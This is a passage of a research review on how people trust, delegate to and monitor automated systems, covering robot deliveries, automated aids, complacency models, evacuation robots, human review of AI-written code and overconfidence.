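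Convenience does not seem to explain why participants delegated complex deliveries less often. Steering a robot to several rooms presumably takes more effort than steering it to one, so convenience should have led people to delegate complex deliveries more often. Some participants may still have been willing to lose a few points for convenience, since the points did not account for the effort of steering and participants received $12 for about an hour's work.

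The robot's success rate gave participants no reason to treat the two kinds of delivery differently, but they apparently had to discover this for themselves, and most people would expect otherwise. Suppose a robot finds each room 95 per cent of the time. Under the experiment's points system, sending it to one room earns 42.5 points on average, which is better than steering. Its chance of finding three rooms in a row is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, so sending it to three earns 28.6 points on average, which is slightly worse than steering. Someone who believed the robot worked this way would be right to delegate the simple delivery and steer the complex one themselves.

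Real robots often get worse as tasks get more complex. *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021) describes an experiment in which people either steered a robot with some assistance or left it to navigate by itself. Performance on the simple task was better when the robot navigated by itself, but people steering it did better on the complex task, where the automation failed more often. The hospital participants may have been following a rule that works well elsewhere, which is to rely on robots less as tasks get more complex.

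How well people apply such a rule may depend on what they know about the task. In an experiment on managing investment portfolios, Zhao and Gao found that expertise helped people delegate effectively to an AI when the task was uncertain but hindered them when it was predictable. Novices gained more than experts from delegating when the task was predictable, but could lose more when it was uncertain.

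### How outcomes on easy and hard tasks change trust

In the model of the hospital deliveries, a failure reduces trust by the same amount whether the robot had to find one room or several. Other experiments suggest that the reduction depends on how difficult the task is.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every decision. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested them 40 times on which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants answered, saw an automated aid's suggestion, and answered again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

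| First answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Participants' trust in the aid rose more when it corrected their mistake than when it confirmed their correct answer. Trust fell most when the aid led them to abandon a correct answer, though that drop was not significantly larger than the drop when both the aid and the participant were wrong from the start (*p* = .07). Even the smallest average drop after the aid made a mistake was nearly twice the largest average rise after it was right.

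These averages imply that an aid needs a better record on easy tasks than on hard ones to keep the trust it has. Gains and losses in trust cancel out if the aid is right about 76 per cent of the time on pictures that a participant recognises without help (a gain of 1.2 and a loss of 3.7), and about 69 per cent of the time on pictures that she gets wrong alone (a gain of 1.9 and a loss of 4.2). This is only a rough guide to the effect of difficulty, which Yang and colleagues did not vary. With two pictures to choose from, half of all guesses are right, so some of the "easy" pictures were hard ones that the participant guessed correctly.

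Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) did vary the difficulty of a task in which people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first of two experiments, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on hard ones. In the second, it made mistakes either only on hard trials or on both kinds. People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the hard trials too, and they performed worse overall. Whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms made little difference.

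These participants seem to have reasoned that a machine that fails at an easy task must be even worse at a hard one. That is usually sensible to conclude about a person, but the tasks that are hard for machines can be different from those that are hard for people. The supervisor's software might miss a walker in an open field because of glare on wet grass, yet detect body heat through mist better than she can. If she stops trusting the software after that mistake, she loses its help in mist, when she needs it most.

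Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how trust moves between tasks in both directions. Their 32 participants saw a real robot fetch objects and find its way around a mock apartment, or rode in a simulated self-driving car. Each person watched the machine succeed at two tasks or fail at two, then rated how much they trusted it to do three others. Participants sorted the tasks into easy and hard. Many hard tasks were easy tasks with more going on around them, such as merging into a lane with other cars in it, so they were also more complex.

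Seeing a machine succeed at a hard task made people trust it with easier ones, but seeing it succeed at an easy task raised their trust for harder ones much less. After people saw the car succeed at hard tasks, their trust in it for an easier one was within 1.25 points, on a seven-point scale, of their trust for the tasks they had watched. After they saw it succeed at easy tasks, the gap for a harder one was 2.43 points. Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for the household robot, though their text gives the averages the wrong way round, probably by mistake. After failures the pattern seemed to reverse, with distrust spreading more readily from easy tasks to hard ones. The reversal was not statistically significant, but it agrees with what Madhavan and colleagues found.

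Each of these averages comes from only about eight people, who had nothing to lose if the machine failed. If the result holds more widely, it will be harder to build trust gradually by starting a machine on small jobs. A supervisor who has watched a drone cross fifty open fields may still hesitate to send it into the woods, even if it flies just as well there.

The result also suggests why delegation could fall in the hospital while the model's measure of trust stayed the same. The model uses a single level of trust in the robots, regardless of the delivery. Soh and colleagues compared people's answers to a general trust questionnaire with their trust in the machine for particular tasks. The two correlated strongly (.93 to .94) when the task was much like those people had just watched, but less strongly (.5 to .6) when the task was of a different type. A hospital participant could therefore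 trust the robots in general but doubt that one would find four rooms.

The order in which people see good and bad performance also matters. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, had 80 people search a hidden grid for odd circles alongside software agents. The agents reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the circles they found, and moved around the grid in one of three ways. People trusted the more capable agents more, but capability explained only about a fifth of the variation in their ratings. When capability changed from one trial to the next, a model that also included earlier trials predicted average trust with about a third less error.

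Dekarske and colleagues gave everyone the same size of grid and the same 20 seconds, so their experiment does not show how complexity affects trust. But a machine that does well on simple jobs and badly on complex ones would also perform unevenly, and how much a supervisor trusted it with a job might then depend partly on which kind she had just seen it do.

### Why might delegation fall when reliance on advice rises?

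The fall in the hospital deliveries is unusual. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviews studies in which, as their task got harder, people depended more on an aid that was always present. In the few studies where people could choose whether to switch automation on, difficulty made no difference. However, one of those studies had only 10 participants, and another changed many things at once.

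Patton therefore ran a larger experiment with 155 students, who matched package codes while watching for trucks that were ready to leave. They could switch on an alert for the trucks, which was right 86 per cent of the time. Patton made the matching harder without adding parts to the task by using codes with similar-looking letters. Accuracy fell from 93 to 81 per cent on the packages and from 63 to 57 per cent on the trucks. Students still switched the alert on about equally often at both levels of difficulty (60 against 55 per cent, not a significant difference). Because the alert only signalled when to act, using it was closer to delegation than taking ordinary advice is, but students did not hand over the whole job.

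Self-confidence may explain why the students didn't ask for more help. They did worse on the harder version, but their confidence in handling the trucks themselves hardly changed (6.6 against 6.3 out of 10). In Gao and Lee's model, preference for the machine is trust minus self-confidence, so it stays the same if neither changes. Confidence did help to predict which students used the alert. Those who never switched it on had much more confidence in themselves than trust in the alert, and those who switched it on at both levels had the smallest gap between the two.

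Patton's later experiments show that difficulty can affect whether people use automation if they notice it. The second had four levels of difficulty, and use of the automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, she changed how hard the task seemed without changing how hard it was, and perceived workload influenced whether people used the automation. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also proposes that how hard people think a task is affects what they think they and the AI can each do, and therefore what they delegate.

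It is less clear whether self-confidence should rise or fall as tasks get harder. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams*, start from the finding that people tend to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones, which would lead them to delegate the hard ones. Patton cites research in which people overestimate their own performance, especially on hard tasks, which would lead them to keep those. Both findings can be true, since someone can overestimate her score on a hard test and still think most people did better. What she delegates may then depend on whether she compares the machine with her own expected score or with other people's.

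A second possible reason, suggested by Mangalindan and colleagues, is that people see a greater risk of failure in complex tasks and so become more cautious. This is plausible, and it would affect delegation more than advice, because someone who checks each piece of advice can catch a mistake before it does any harm. But the researchers did not measure perceived risk, and the penalty for a failed delivery was 100 points at both levels of complexity, so the experiment can't show whether risk was the reason. Testing this would require changing the penalty while keeping the number of rooms the same.

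The third is how easily people can do the task themselves. Hornbæk's *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* describes a study by Roy and others in which people operating a simulated crane chose between continuing with automation and taking over. Their choice depended on how accurate they thought the automation was and how easy the task was to do by hand. This supports the idea that ease matters, but it doesn't show that ease explains the effect of complexity.

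How well people can do the task themselves could explain much of the contrast between advice and delegation. In Salimzadeh and Gadiraju's experiment on trip planning, people did much worse on their own when the trips were complex, so they had good reason to rely more on the AI's advice. In the hospital experiment, participants who steered the robot themselves earned a guaranteed 30 points however many rooms it had to visit, so complexity gave them a reason to doubt the robot without making steering less rewarding. The two kinds of experiment could therefore give opposite results even if people think about advice and delegation in the same way. A fair comparison would use the same tasks for both and make people's own performance fall by the same amount in both as complexity rises.

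The hospital participants also finished steering before they started counting, so taking over never interfered with their other work. The supervisor in the valley has to leave three drones unwatched to take over one, so she may delegate more complex tasks than the participants did, even if she shares their doubts about such tasks.

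## What happens to checking when people have too much to do?

A supervisor who lets a drone fly itself must still decide how often to check it while three other aircraft and a radio also need her attention. She is complacent if she checks it less often than its failures warrant. Even when the route is easy and the drone's display is clear, she may check too little because she has so much else to do.

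### Complacency and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the experiment behind much of the research on complacency. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored it for faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participants were supposed to catch. They caught substantially fewer of these when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching for faults was their only task, they caught them very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

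The single-task result shows that the faults weren't too hard to see and that participants knew what to look for. Boredom probably doesn't explain the missed faults either, because just watching for faults is surely duller than watching for them while flying. The multi-task condition added tasks that competed for the participants' attention.

The monitoring task also varies in complexity. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew by hand while watching several aircraft displays for failures. They monitored worse when the displays demanded more thought, when the system was more reliable and when they had used it for longer. The researchers also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions, which is closer to how often real equipment fails than a failure every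 few minutes. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) adds that performance on the more demanding displays kept getting worse as people gained experience.

In these studies, people trusted more reliable systems more but monitored them less well. Reliability could have caused both changes separately, so these results don't show that trust made people check less. Bailey also found that people who reported more trust monitored worse overall, which is better evidence of a direct link between trust and poor monitoring, though it is still a correlation.

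In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey give a general account of complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the ones people have to do by hand. They link it to automation bias, which covers two kinds of error people make when a machine gives them advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't point it out, and a commission error is following a wrong recommendation. They conclude that experts as well as novices are complacent, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If so, telling the supervisor to be more careful would achieve little. It might help more to give her fewer drones, or to hand some of the flying back to her at quiet moments (adaptive task allocation).

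### When is it sensible to check less?

An operator can miss many of a drone's failures without being complacent. Checking the drone takes attention from her other tasks, and if it rarely fails, most checks find nothing wrong. Judging whether she checked too little requires knowing how often she should check, which can be calculated with a simple model.

Suppose the supervisor looks at the drone every *T* minutes and each look costs her *k* points of other work. Failures occur at a rate of *f* per minute, and each does *h* points of harm for every minute that she doesn't notice it. If failures are rare, one goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, so her total loss per minute is

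*k*/*T* + *fhT*/2.

The first term falls as she waits longer between looks and the second rises. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*k*/*fh*).

In the table, *h* is 2 points, and looking is assumed to lose her 1 point when she has little else to do and 4 when she is busy. The last column gives her chance of noticing a failure within a minute, which a researcher might use to score her.

| Situation | Cost of a look | One failure every | Best interval | Noticed within a minute |
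|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, unreliable drone | 1 | 100 minutes | 10 minutes | 10% |
| Busy, unreliable drone | 4 | 100 minutes | 20 minutes | 5% |
| Quiet, reliable drone | 1 | 10,000 minutes | 100 minutes | 1% |
| Busy, reliable drone | 4 | 10,000 minutes | 200 minutes | 0.5% |

Her detection rate falls to a twentieth between the first row and the last, although she checks exactly as often as she should in both. The model also reproduces the single-task result. If she has nothing else to do, watching the drone takes no time from other tasks, so she should watch it all the time however reliable it is. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants did roughly that. Their experiment therefore shows that other tasks draw attention away from the automation, but people could be sensible to divide their attention this way.

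The same applies to Bailey and Scerbo's results. Each look at a display takes more effort when the display requires more thought, and is less useful when the system is more reliable. Even the finding that practice did not cure complacency is what one would expect if people had little to correct.

Experience is harder to defend as a reason to check less, because a long run without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. After 1,000 minutes without a failure, the supervisor can be 95 per cent confident only that the drone fails less than about once in 333 minutes. If it fails that often, she should look every 18 minutes in quiet conditions. She would be complacent to look only every 100 minutes, an interval that suits a drone known to fail once in 10,000 minutes. To show complacency, experimenters would need to set penalties for looking and for missing a failure, then compare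 how often people look with how often they should.

A heavier load hurts the supervisor's results even when she checks sensibly. With the unreliable drone, she loses 0.1 points per minute to unnoticed failures when she has little to do and 0.2 when she is busy, even though she picks the best checking interval each time. In Cofta's model, choosing a machine sensibly near full capacity also doesn't protect her from the effects of her load.

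### Using a robot and watching it

People can use a machine and still watch it, but an observer often can't tell whether they are watching. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had 11 students supervise a simulated robot that collected groceries from shelves. Each student also had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball on a second screen. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time when its path to an item was clear (low complexity) and 75 per cent when something blocked it (high complexity). The robot sometimes asked for help. When it didn't, the student could leave it alone or interrupt and collect the item with a joystick.

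The researchers fitted a formula for the probability that a student would leave the robot alone, given her trust in it and her engagement in the tracking task. They estimated engagement, on a scale from 0 to 10, from how well she had tracked the ball in the previous trial. With *T* now standing for trust and *G* for engagement, the probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*aT* + *bG* + *c*))),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.20, 0.40 and −2.7 for blocked items and 0.09, 0.08 and 3.6 for clear ones. The table works out some values.

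| Trust | Engagement | Leaves robot alone, clear path | Leaves robot alone, blocked path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 99% | 48% |
| 3 | 9 | 99% | 82% |
| 7 | 5 | 99% | 67% |
| 7 | 9 | 99% | 91% |

When the path was clear, students hardly ever interrupted the robot, so neither trust nor engagement made much difference. When it was blocked, moving from moderate to high engagement affected interruptions more than moving from low to fairly high trust. A student who had little trust in the robot but was absorbed in tracking was more likely to leave it alone than one who trusted it more but was less absorbed. Here too, reliance can change a lot without a change in trust.

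This does not show that the tracking task caused the reliance. Someone who worries about the robot will watch it, track the ball badly and interrupt more often, so low engagement with the tracking task may be a sign of distrust. Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest this themselves. They also point out that students interrupted less often than in their earlier study, which had no second task (a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.173). That comparison is closer to a test of workload, but the two experiments had different participants, and 11 people is a small sample.

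If being busy did make students rely more on the robot, it probably helped them. The team gained 3 points when the robot succeeded, lost 4 when it failed, and earned nothing when a student interrupted it. Leaving the robot alone earned an average of 0.96 × 3 − 0.04 × 4 = 2.72 points when the path was clear and 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points when it was blocked. Interrupting was therefore the worse choice in both cases, and students who interrupted also failed the tracking trial.

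The students who left the robot alone may have judged it good enough, or they may not have looked, but with this robot the result was the same. If its success rate on blocked items had dropped below 4 in 7, interrupting would have been better on the collection task, and only students who were still watching would have noticed.

### Time pressure in an emergency

An emergency leaves people little time to check anything. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes one that a team led by Paul Robinette staged in a real building in 2016. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at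 the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up studies with other volunteers, the robot failed more obviously. An experimenter told some of them that it had broken down, and some still followed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit, according to Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016).

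The sample is small but large enough to show that most people in this situation followed the robot. It is less informative about whether the robot's earlier mistakes mattered. Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen them, and although all 13 followed, the true rate could be as low as 75 per cent (the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). The mistakes could therefore have put off a sizeable minority without the experiment detecting it.

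Time pressure may be one reason people followed the robot. According to Georgia Tech, the researchers guessed that it became an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust when they had to act quickly. People had been far less forgiving in the team's computer simulations. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) note that a single mistake had caused a large loss of trust in their past experiments, and they then tested apologies and promises with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. But the simulations and the real building differed in more than urgency, because people met the robot in person only in the building. Everyone there also heard the alarm, so the experiment had no unhurried group for comparison.

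The volunteers may not have felt hurried. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations from the researchers, including that people sensed no real danger, were being polite or wanted to complete the study. Following the robot was also not clearly a mistake, because smoke filled the hallway they had entered through and the other direction may have looked safer. The dark, blocked room is a clearer case of overreliance, but very few people faced it.

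A later experiment with more people found a similarly high rate. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) tested 112 people under various conditions, and 95.28 per cent followed the robot's guidance. The study mainly compared how quickly people got out when several robots guided them instead of one. The high rate supports the finding that people usually follow a guide robot in an evacuation, but not the more worrying finding that they do so straight after seeing it fail.

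### More code than people can review

Software companies now face the supervisor's problem on a large scale, because AI agents can write code faster than people can read it. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year.

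Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more developers, so the total more than tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The figures are approximate.

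| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more code in total than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment. Automated reviewers handled much of the extra work, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

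He and colleagues found that several measures of quality hardly changed. The proportion of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly level, and the proportion that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change was merged. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for.

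Reverts are a poor test of whether review got worse. Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and people who read less code will notice fewer faults. Many faults also never lead to a revert, because developers patch them later or live with code that is harder to maintain, and two weeks is a short time for such problems to appear. The company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written, which would make AI-written code look better than it should when compared with other code. The number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays steady. If developers revert 2 in every 100 changes and the volume triples, reverts rise from 2 to about 6, and users meet three times as many faulty changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and they do not rule out a loss of quality.

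The evidence suggests that human review fell because reviewers had too much to do, rather than because they trusted AI-written code more. Among changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. They also wrote about 9 per cent more comments on the AI-written changes, which took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers who trusted AI-written code too much would presumably have approved it with little scrutiny, but those at this company seem to have been at least as careful with it once they looked. These comparisons rest on less data towards the end of the period, when almost everything was AI-written.

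*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a larger comparison that fits this reading. It covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it seems to come more from which contributors used AI than from how reviewers treated AI-written code. The review rate was much lower for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", and fell to about 40 per cent in repositories that were active throughout. But these contributors' rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use, so AI can't account for most of the difference between them and other contributors.

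The evidence from volunteer projects is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for code that people wrote alone. An outsider's code probably needs more checking, so this looks more like misplaced trust than the company's figures do. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than those from people, even though agents' pull requests were merged faster on average. The paper suggests that the agents' changes may have been more limited in scope. If so, some of the lighter checking was appropriate, because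 a small change takes less time to read.

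## How do people misjudge complexity?

A code reviewer who spends less time on a small change is assuming that small changes are simple. They usually are, but one altered line can break a dozen other parts of a program. People make similar assumptions whenever they decide how far to rely on a machine. They can overlook parts of the task or the links between them, misjudge their own ability at it, or assume that it is as hard for the machine as it is for them.

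Any one of these mistakes can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the supervisor in the valley can let a drone search a wood by itself or steer it by hand. If it searches by itself, it flies between the trees and gets through each gap 95 per cent of the time. If she steers, she keeps it above the treetops, so the number of gaps doesn't matter, and she completes the search 75 per cent of the time. Failures are equally bad either way. Letting the drone search by itself is the better choice in a wood with four gaps (0.95⁴, or 81 per cent) and the worse one in a wood with eight (0.95⁸, or 66 per cent). In each row of the table, she makes one mistake and gets everything else right.

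| Her mistake | Drone's real chance | Her real chance | What she believes | What she does | Searches lost in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task: she sees four gaps, but there are eight | 66% | 75% | Drone 81% | Leaves it to the drone (overreliance) | 9 |
| Her ability: there are four gaps, but she overrates herself | 81% | 75% | Herself 85% | Steers by hand (underreliance) | 6 |
| The machine: there are four gaps and a low sun, which dazzles the drone's camera but not her | 60% | 75% | Drone 81% | Leaves it to the drone (overreliance) | 15 |

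Each mistake can also happen in the opposite direction. For example, if a drone operator sees eight gaps where there are four, she steers by hand when she should have let the drone fly itself.

### Overestimating how well one understands the task

Many people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips until they have to explain how they work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil tested it in 2002, in an experiment that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including zips and can openers. They wrote a causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. They rated their understanding lower after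 trying to explain than before.

Participants overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), stories (such as film plots) or procedures (such as cooking pasta). People may misjudge tasks in a similar way. The list of bookings for the traveller's rail holiday is a procedure, and she may judge its length fairly well. The effect of one cancelled train on every later booking is more like a mechanism. If the comparison holds, people will tend to underestimate coordinative and dynamic complexity more than the number of acts. This is a guess, because the participants did not rate the complexity of tasks.

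*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. A supervisor who has pressed a drone's return button a hundred times may believe she knows how the drone finds its way back, without considering what happens when trees block its signal.

People's ratings of their own understanding fall after they try to explain political policies, as well as zips and can openers. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* found this with a much larger sample than earlier studies had used. The meaning of the fall is less clear. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) report three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing made people say they knew less about unrelated things. After trying to explain a zip, for instance, they reported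 knowing less about how snow forms. Explaining a zip can't expose a gap in anyone's knowledge of snow, so at least part of the fall seems to be a general loss of confidence. Asking a supervisor to explain her drone might therefore make her more cautious about every task, including the ones she had judged correctly.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes explanations easier to get, because people may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one. The experiments did not let people hand anything to a machine, so the step from a shallow understanding of the task to overreliance, in the first row of the table, is an inference.

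### Overestimating oneself on hard tasks

In a typical experiment on confidence, people say whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population and how sure they are, from 50 per cent (a guess) to 100. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that when people gave an answer a 90 per cent chance of being right, they were right only about 75 per cent of the time. They also cite a 1977 study in which people who were certain of an answer were wrong about 20 per cent of the time, yet were confident enough to risk money on their answers.

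How people misjudge their own ability seems to depend on difficulty. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people overestimated themselves on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75 per cent right, and underestimated themselves on easier sets. This pattern, called the hard-easy effect, would lead people to rely too little on a machine when a task is hard and too much when it is easy. However, the questions varied in difficulty rather than complexity, since even the hard ones had very few parts.

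Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, is statistical. The confidence scale runs from 50 to 100 per cent, so people who are right half the time cannot look underconfident, and people who are always right cannot look overconfident. Occasional careless ratings will therefore push the first group's average towards overconfidence and the second's towards underconfidence. Researchers also calculate overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, so a group that happens to get unlucky questions will score lower on accuracy and higher on overconfidence, even if its members judge themselves perfectly.

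Overconfidence also depends on how the questions are chosen. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 data sets that used questions picked by experimenters with 35 that used questions drawn at random from a defined field, such as all German cities above a certain size. Average confidence was 73 per cent in both groups, but people answered 64 per cent of the picked questions correctly and 72 per cent of the random ones. They were therefore overconfident by 9 percentage points on the picked questions and by 1 on the random ones. Experimenters may have favoured questions with surprising answers, which people get wrong by relying on knowledge that is usually reliable.

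Even when questions were chosen at random, people appeared more overconfident on harder sets. Juslin and colleagues then corrected their own laboratory's data for the effects of the ends of the confidence scale and for the use of accuracy to measure both difficulty and overconfidence.

| Share of answers people get right | Stated confidence predicted from the random questions | The same after both corrections |
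|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 53% |
| 100% | 86% | 94% |

After the corrections, the relationship between difficulty and overconfidence was no longer statistically significant. Juslin and colleagues advise caution about this result because each correction rests on assumptions, and errors in those assumptions could add up.

The size of the effect can decide whether people rely on a machine wisely. Suppose the supervisor is right on about half of her misty photographs, the software is right on about 58 per cent of them, and she follows whichever she thinks is more accurate. If she believes she is right 62 per cent of the time, she overrules the software and gets about 8 more photographs in 100 wrong than if she had deferred to it. If she believes she is right 53 per cent of the time, she defers, as she should. Now suppose the photographs are so clear that she is always right, and the software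 is right on 90 per cent of them. She would wrongly defer if she believed she was right 86 per cent of the time, but not if she believed she was right 94 per cent of the time.

The objection still leaves some reason for concern. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derives the conditions for the hard-easy effect mathematically and concludes that all types of judges show it in almost all realistic situations. Observing the effect therefore reveals little about its cause, which matters for reliance. If people only make errors when they turn a feeling of confidence into a number, they may still choose well by following the feeling. But if they can't tell how hard a task is and assume something close to their usual success rate, they will overrate themselves on hard tasks and may act on that judgment. Juslin and colleagues accept that an imperfect link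 between confidence and accuracy is a more genuine effect than the others, but they doubt that it shows a bias in how people think.

*Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites a 2007 study by Moore and Small, which found that on hard tasks, people overestimated their own scores but also thought they did worse than others. These two tendencies could have opposite effects on delegation.

### Judging a machine by its other work

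In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) measured what people delegate to a machine when they see it do well at one task and badly at another. In a preregistered online experiment, 611 people played a farmer who had to use hours of sunshine, temperature and wind speed to predict how much water two invented crops needed. They had instructions to focus on wind speed and ignore temperature for the easy crop, but had to work out the rule for the hard crop themselves.

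Participants studied 20 past cases that showed the AI's errors on both crops, then made 10 practice predictions with feedback. In each of 10 paid rounds, they predicted both crops' needs. For each crop, they chose whether to submit their own prediction or the AI's, without seeing the AI's prediction. A perfect prediction earned 35 coins, and each unit of error cost one coin.

The AI made the best possible predictions for both crops in some groups and for only one crop in others. These predictions were wrong by about 2.5 to 3 units on average, while people were wrong by about 8 to 9 units on the easy crop and 12 to 14 on the hard one. Nearly everyone should therefore always have delegated a crop that the AI predicted this well. The crops' needs also varied at random, either by a little every time or by a lot about one time in five. The table shows how often people delegated a crop for which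 the AI made the best possible predictions.

| Crop and random variation | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy, large and rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard, small and constant | 78% | 73% (not significant) |
| Hard, large and rare | 71% | 82% |

When the AI made bad predictions for the hard crop, people delegated the easy one less often, although the AI was just as good at it. The experiment measured this underreliance directly. Keeping the easy crop instead of delegating it cost the average person nearly 6 coins a round, so the fall of 11 percentage points in delegation cost only about 0.6 coins a round. People lost much more because they were generally reluctant to delegate the easy crop, which they kept about half the time even when the AI was good at everything.

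People can reasonably judge a machine on one task by its work on another, but these participants had already seen 30 of the AI's predictions for the easy crop and could learn little more about its skill there from its errors on the hard crop. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were similar, so some people may have formed a single opinion of how well the AI predicted water needs. They might be less likely to do so when the tasks differ more, as with a drone that flies well but takes poor photographs.

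Beliefs about accuracy explain only part of the result. With small, constant variation, people who saw the AI fail on the hard crop also lost confidence in its predictions for the easy one. With large, rare variation, their estimates of its accuracy on the easy crop did not change significantly, but they still delegated less and rated the AI as less reliable and trustworthy overall. They may have relied more on their general opinion of the AI than on what they knew about its record on that crop.

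Errors on the easy crop did not clearly make the farmers less likely to delegate the hard one, and in one setting the farmers delegated it more after such errors. Madhavan and colleagues had found the opposite with target searches, where people who saw an aid fail on easy trials disagreed with it more on hard ones. One difference is that the farmers had a weak alternative to delegating the hard crop. A quarter of them had no confidence at all in their own predictions for it, compared with 5 per cent for the easy crop. The searches were also a single kind of task at two levels of difficulty, so failure on an easy trial was better evidence of how the aid would perform on hard ones.

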